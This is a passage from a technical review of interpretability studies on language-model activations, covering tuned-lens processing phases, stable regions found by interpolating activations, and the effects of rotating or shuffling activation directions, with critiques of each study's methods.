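Here h is the activation, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix A and the vector b are trained so that the readout of h̃ matches the model's final prediction. The researchers then measured how similar neighbouring layers were in the directions on which A acts most strongly. The similarity rose, stayed fairly level and then fell, which they interpret as three phases.

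| Phase | Average share of depth | Positions where the plain logit lens finds the final token | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | About 1% | Add candidate tokens |
| Middle | 59% | 3–10% | Raise one candidate above the others |
| Late | 21% | 30–50% | Write the choice in a form the readout can use |

The trained lens's top candidate matched the final token much earlier. It was correct at 20% to 33% of positions after the first layer (the paper gives different figures in different places) and at about 56% in the middle phase. A low cosine between an early activation and the answer's unembedding vector is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks information about the answer.

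The first-layer result may be less impressive than it looks, because the last token alone often makes the next one easy to guess. For example, "States" often follows "United", and a trained linear map can learn such pairs. A lens trained on the embeddings would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

The number of phases is partly an assumption, because Lombardo and colleagues looked for one boundary in each half of the network, which always produces three phases. The curves do fit a single broad peak well, but the fall at the end could have another cause. Activations near the last layer need little correction, so A may be small and its strongest directions partly arbitrary, which would also make neighbouring layers look different.

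In deeper models, most of the extra layers go to the middle phase. Each additional layer lengthened this phase by about 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo 2. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the extra layers help models choose between candidates. They acknowledge that this interpretation rests on correlations, since they did not intervene on the models.

### Stable regions

Interventions can test whether equal changes in an activation have equal effects on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation gradually from one prompt's value to another's. If A and B are the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer, they replaced A with

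A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the endpoint moved.

One experiment in Qwen2 0.5B used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. For "The house at the end of the street was", followed by "very" or "in", the endpoint hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of", followed by "mist" or "dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. The paper interprets the flat stretches as stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and the jump as the boundary between two regions. On this reading, the prompts ending in "very" and "in" lie in different regions, while those ending in "mist" and "dust" lie in the same one.

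They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the endpoint moved at a nearly constant rate. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

The path itself causes a little of the jump. If A and B have equal lengths and are at right angles, the direction of the mixture turns twice as fast halfway along as at either end. The nearly constant rate of turning in untrained models suggests that this effect is small, so training must produce most of the sharpness.

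The claim that regions correspond to meaning has less support. It rests mainly on three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and Janiak and colleagues report that the contrast between such pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. "Very" and "in" also tend to be followed by different parts of speech, so the regions may reflect grammar or the expected next token more than meaning. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), the workshop version of the study, describes the experiments as preliminary and suggests that the regions might help models correct errors.

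Stable regions limit how well angles predict changes in the model's output. An activation could turn by 20° with almost no effect if it stays inside a region, but crossing a boundary could change the predicted token even if the turn is only 2°. This may partly explain why the correlations between cosine distance and KL divergence are modest.

### Later tests and other interventions

Researchers also call the flat stretches activation plateaus. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) used the same kind of gradual replacement to look for the parts of the model that produce them. In a later comment, Shinkle explains that attention can in principle produce plateaus, because softmax flattens out when one token receives nearly all the attention. However, attention turned out not to cause the plateaus in real models.

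A straight path between two activations changes both norm and direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) isolates direction by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its norm constant. The test uses the last-token activations of 30 five-token prompts and takes the median response. According to the paper, models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two rotations through the same angle can affect the output differently. The paper also reports more pronounced plateaus when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

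Guda's interventions show that directions far from the prediction direction still affect the models' output. About an eighth of the way through each network, Guda altered the part of the activation left after removing the prediction direction and the most variable other directions. Shuffling this remainder's coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length, changed the next-token prediction by an average KL divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.047 for halving its length. When the models generated longer text, 6.1% of outputs stayed identical after the shuffling and sign flips, and 38.8% after the halving.

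The comparison exaggerates the importance of direction because the two changes differ in size. Halving a vector moves it by half its length, while randomising its direction moves it by about 1.4 times its length, or 2.8 times as far. If KL divergence grew with the square of the change, this alone would produce an eightfold difference. Guda measured a sixtyfold difference. Normalisation also undoes much of the halving when the halved part makes up most of the activation. Guda cites a study of Pythia models that matched the size of the changes and still found that changing the angle was more harmful.

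In another experiment, Guda rotated activations at a point about 70% of the way through each network, at every step of text generation. The rotation was within the 12 directions where activations varied most, after excluding the prediction direction. It changed the first output token for 64% of prompts, compared with 28% for a rotation within the next 16 directions. All these directions are perpendicular to the prediction direction, so later blocks must convert changes along them into changes in the prediction. The first rotation probably moved activations further because its directions had more variance, which could explain why its effect appeared sooner.

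A large change in direction can also nearly disappear by the late layers. When Guda rotated the most variable part once, at an early layer, its direction changed by about 102° on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2° of its original direction in all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Later blocks may have corrected the change, or their longer outputs may have outweighed it.

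Unlike correlational studies, interventions can create activations the model would never produce. Shuffling thousands of coordinates almost certainly does so, and the resulting damage may reveal little about ordinary differences between inputs. Small rotations of real activations are safer. Mudarisov and colleagues suggest intervening where an endpoint is about to become a competitor or stop being one. To test whether the endpoint an activation is closest to affects the predicted token, researchers could rotate the activation by the same small angle towards its own endpoint, towards a competitor and in a random direction.
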